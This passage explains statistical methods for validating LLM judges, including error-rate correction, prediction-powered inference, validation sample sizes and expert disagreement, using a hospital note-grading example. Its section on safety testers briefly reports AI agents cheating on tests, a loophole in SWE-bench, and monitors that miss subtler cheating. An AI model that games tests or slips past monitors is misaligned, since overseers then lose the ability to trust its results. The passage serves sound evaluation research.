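In practice, the hospital has to estimate the judge's error rates. Suppose experts mark 100 faulty notes and 100 sound ones, and the hospital compares the judge's verdicts with theirs. The corrected estimate of the share of faulty notes is then 10%, with a margin of about 10 points however many notes the judge grades. With a judge this weak, the hospital would do better to have the experts mark 200 notes chosen at random and count the faulty ones, which would give a margin of only 4.2 points.

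*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a formula for when a judge is good enough that correcting its verdicts beats simply counting the experts' marks. If one answer in ten is faulty and the judge is equally accurate on faulty and sound answers, it has to be right about 93% of the time. None of the seven judges tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than most. The much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

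Developers can save money by measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every system it grades. Fiedler tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), using exam answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows d − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one.

| Judge | Subject | Grading Gemma 3 | Grading Qwen 2.5 |
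|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Maths | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large | Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Maths | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's biology answers than Qwen's. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen in biology, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49, which made the wrong ranking look more convincing.

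Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Even in maths, where the two models were nearly tied and the judges' error rates looked fairly similar, the shared correction produced a clear gap. Fiedler recommends measuring d − f separately for each system and making weaker claims when it is low or varies. The experiment covers only two models and focuses on two subjects, so it doesn't show how often reusing error rates leads to the wrong choice.

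### Combining expert marks with machine grades

The hospital can get more from its experts by having them mark a random sample of the notes the judge grades. Say the judge grades 10,000 notes and flags 7.6%. Experts mark 200 of them and find errors in 20, or 10%, while the judge flags 15 of the 200, or 7.5%. The judge's figure for the sample is 2.5 points too low, so the hospital adds 2.5 points to 7.6% and estimates that 10.1% of all 10,000 notes contain errors.

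Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. A refined version, PPI++, relies less on the judge when its verdicts predict the experts' marks poorly. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ was the only method that correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, though its estimate of the lead was about three times too large.

The notes that the experts mark have to be representative of the notes the hospital wants to know about. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if errors are more common in the expert-marked set than in the machine-graded one. Rogan and Gladen's correction avoids this problem if d and f are the same in both sets, but it isn't reliable if the machine-graded set has errors that are harder for the judge to catch.

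Shen and colleagues, at University College London and Google DeepMind, estimate the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, choosing the three values that best fit both the experts' marks and the judge's verdicts. With few expert marks, the best fit can include implausible error rates, so the method restricts them to ranges calculated from the marks. Suppose the judge caught 8 of the 20 faulty notes and wrongly flagged 7 of the 180 sound ones. Under the paper's standard settings, the detection rate would have to lie between about 29% and 53%, and the false alarm rate between about 3% and 6%. More expert marks would narrow these ranges. If the true rates lie outside them, the estimate will be biased, but Shen and colleagues accept a little bias in return for less random error.

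In one test, researchers used the method to estimate how often the model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. Its average squared error was about 9% lower than that of the best existing methods. A version that treats responses separately according to the judge's confidence reduced the error by more than 30% when there were few human labels. Squared error is usually inversely proportional to the number of labels, so achieving the same reductions through labeling alone would take roughly 10% and 40% more labels. The method is useful when experts are expensive, but it doesn't remove the need for them.

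The judge's quality matters more than the choice of method, and a judge that misses most errors saves little expert work, however many notes it grades. According to the paper's formulas for the version without restricted ranges, unlimited grading by the example judge would make 200 expert marks about as informative as 240. A judge with the same false alarm rate that caught 90% of errors would make them about as informative as 500.

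### How many known errors a validation needs

Before a hospital lets a judge approve individual notes, it needs evidence that the judge almost never misses an error. Suppose experts collect n faulty notes and the judge catches them all. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of catching all n is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper bound on m is the value at which that probability falls to 5%, approximately 3/n.

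| Known errors, all caught | Upper bound on miss rate | Notes to mark if 1 in 10 is faulty | Notes to mark if 1 in 100 is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 3,000 | 30,000 |

A single miss among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The last column also shows that validation takes experts longer as the note-writing system improves, because they have to read more notes to find each error.

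Few published tests are large enough to support a bound this low. Sun's step-by-step procedure caught all ten flawed proofs, but that result is consistent with a miss rate of up to 26%.

Even a successful test on 300 errors applies only to errors like the ones tested. If only 30 were omitted allergies, the upper bound on the judge's miss rate for omitted allergies would be 10%, not 1%. The hospital could plant more of the errors it fears most, though a judge may find planted errors easier or harder to catch than real ones. It should also keep the test errors away from whoever writes the judge's prompt, since a prompt revised until it catches those 300 errors may do worse on new ones. The hospital also has to measure false alarms.

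### When experts disagree

These calculations assume every answer is either faulty or sound. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, consider cases where more than one rating is reasonable, such as when raters decide whether a comment is toxic. Researchers usually make each rater choose one rating, combine the choices into a single label, and count how often the judge matches it. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters select every rating they consider reasonable.

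Suppose experts review 100 chatbot responses. They consider 10 clearly unsafe and 70 clearly safe, and think either verdict is reasonable for the other 20. When they have to choose, they label all 20 safe. Judge A gets every clear case right but labels the 20 borderline responses unsafe. Judge B labels those 20 safe, but also labels 5 of the 10 clearly unsafe responses as safe. Judge A agrees with the experts' labels on 80% of the responses and judge B on 95%, so the usual validation would favor B, even though only B gave verdicts that the experts consider wrong.

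Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate the toxicity of online comments. In the worst case they report, common validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one the researchers selected by taking ambiguity into account. The gap will often be smaller.

Ambiguity also affects the failure rate itself, which in the example is 10% if the borderline responses count as safe and 30% if they count as unsafe. No correction formula can determine which figure to use. Guerdan and colleagues treat the cut-off as a policy decision. A company that filters messages to children might reasonably set it differently from one that moderates political debate.

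Some disagreements, however, come from a mistake. Two doctors may disagree about a note because one of them didn't notice that it leaves out an allergy, and they would probably agree once the other pointed this out. Recording both answers as acceptable would then hide the mistake.

### How safety testers check their graders

AI safety testers use language models to search records of what AI agents did during tests. In a 2026 evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used one to find agents that cheated. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how many cases it missed by testing it on examples of cheating that people had found. AISI describes its results as lower bounds because the monitor may have overlooked some cases.

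This tests detection directly, but only for the kinds of cheating that people had noticed. Subtler kinds may be harder for both people and the monitor to spot. A lower bound on the rate of cheating is good evidence that a model cheats at least that often, but it can't show that the model rarely cheats.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also used a language model to search its records for cheating. People reviewed every case of successful cheating that the model reported, so readers can be fairly confident that those cases are real, but the review does not show what the model missed. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, recommends sharing test records where possible. Because the coding benchmark SWE-bench had published its records, outsiders could measure how much a newly discovered loophole had affected earlier results.

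*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, measured GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators. GPT-4o labelled responses as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal, and 18 bilingual annotators checked a sample of 3,000. The average kappa was 0.64, which is much better than chance. But kappa doesn't measure how many unsafe responses GPT-4o passed, which someone deciding whether to release a model would most want to know.

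### Human raters also miss errors

Human raters are fallible too, and they are often the only alternative. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI safety bodies in which people checked an LLM judge's verdicts in ten languages. Some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The bodies still concluded that people need to oversee the judge, especially for subtle or mixed responses. In several languages, for example, the tested models gave a warning and then some harmful instructions.

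Low agreement with human graders does not always mean that an LLM is poor at detecting errors. In *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and an LLM grader using OpenAI's o3-mini each marked 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. The assistants agreed on 87% of marks for the quality of the solution, and when they disagreed, it was often because one had missed an error. The LLM grader agreed with them on only 63% to 67% of these marks, but in many of the disagreements it had correctly found a mistake and penalised it more heavily than the assistants did. The study covers only one question on one course, and the researchers suggest using such a grader to point out possible problems while people decide the marks.

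Cost is a stronger argument for LLM judges. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, found that a model with a single rubric graded about as accurately as non-expert people, and sometimes more so, at less than a thousandth of the cost. The human comparison was a small pilot, and RAND still advises developers to check their graders against experts in the field. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) argue that people can't keep up with the number of tests new models need, and report that several models matched human labels well on basic quality and security checks.

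The evidence from the 534 labelled items is weaker for high-stakes uses. One person labelled all of them. Roughly half were positive, so the judges' F1 scores are a poor guide to their precision where failures are rare.

Even a weak judge can make experts more productive. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 notes, of which 1,000 are faulty, and its experts have time to read 500 and catch 90% of the errors they see. They will find about 45 errors if they choose notes at random, and about 237 if they read only notes that the example judge has flagged. That is a strong reason to use the judge, but 600 errors remain among the notes it passed. If doctors used to catch half of all errors and now stopped checking the notes the judge passed, patients would be worse off than before.
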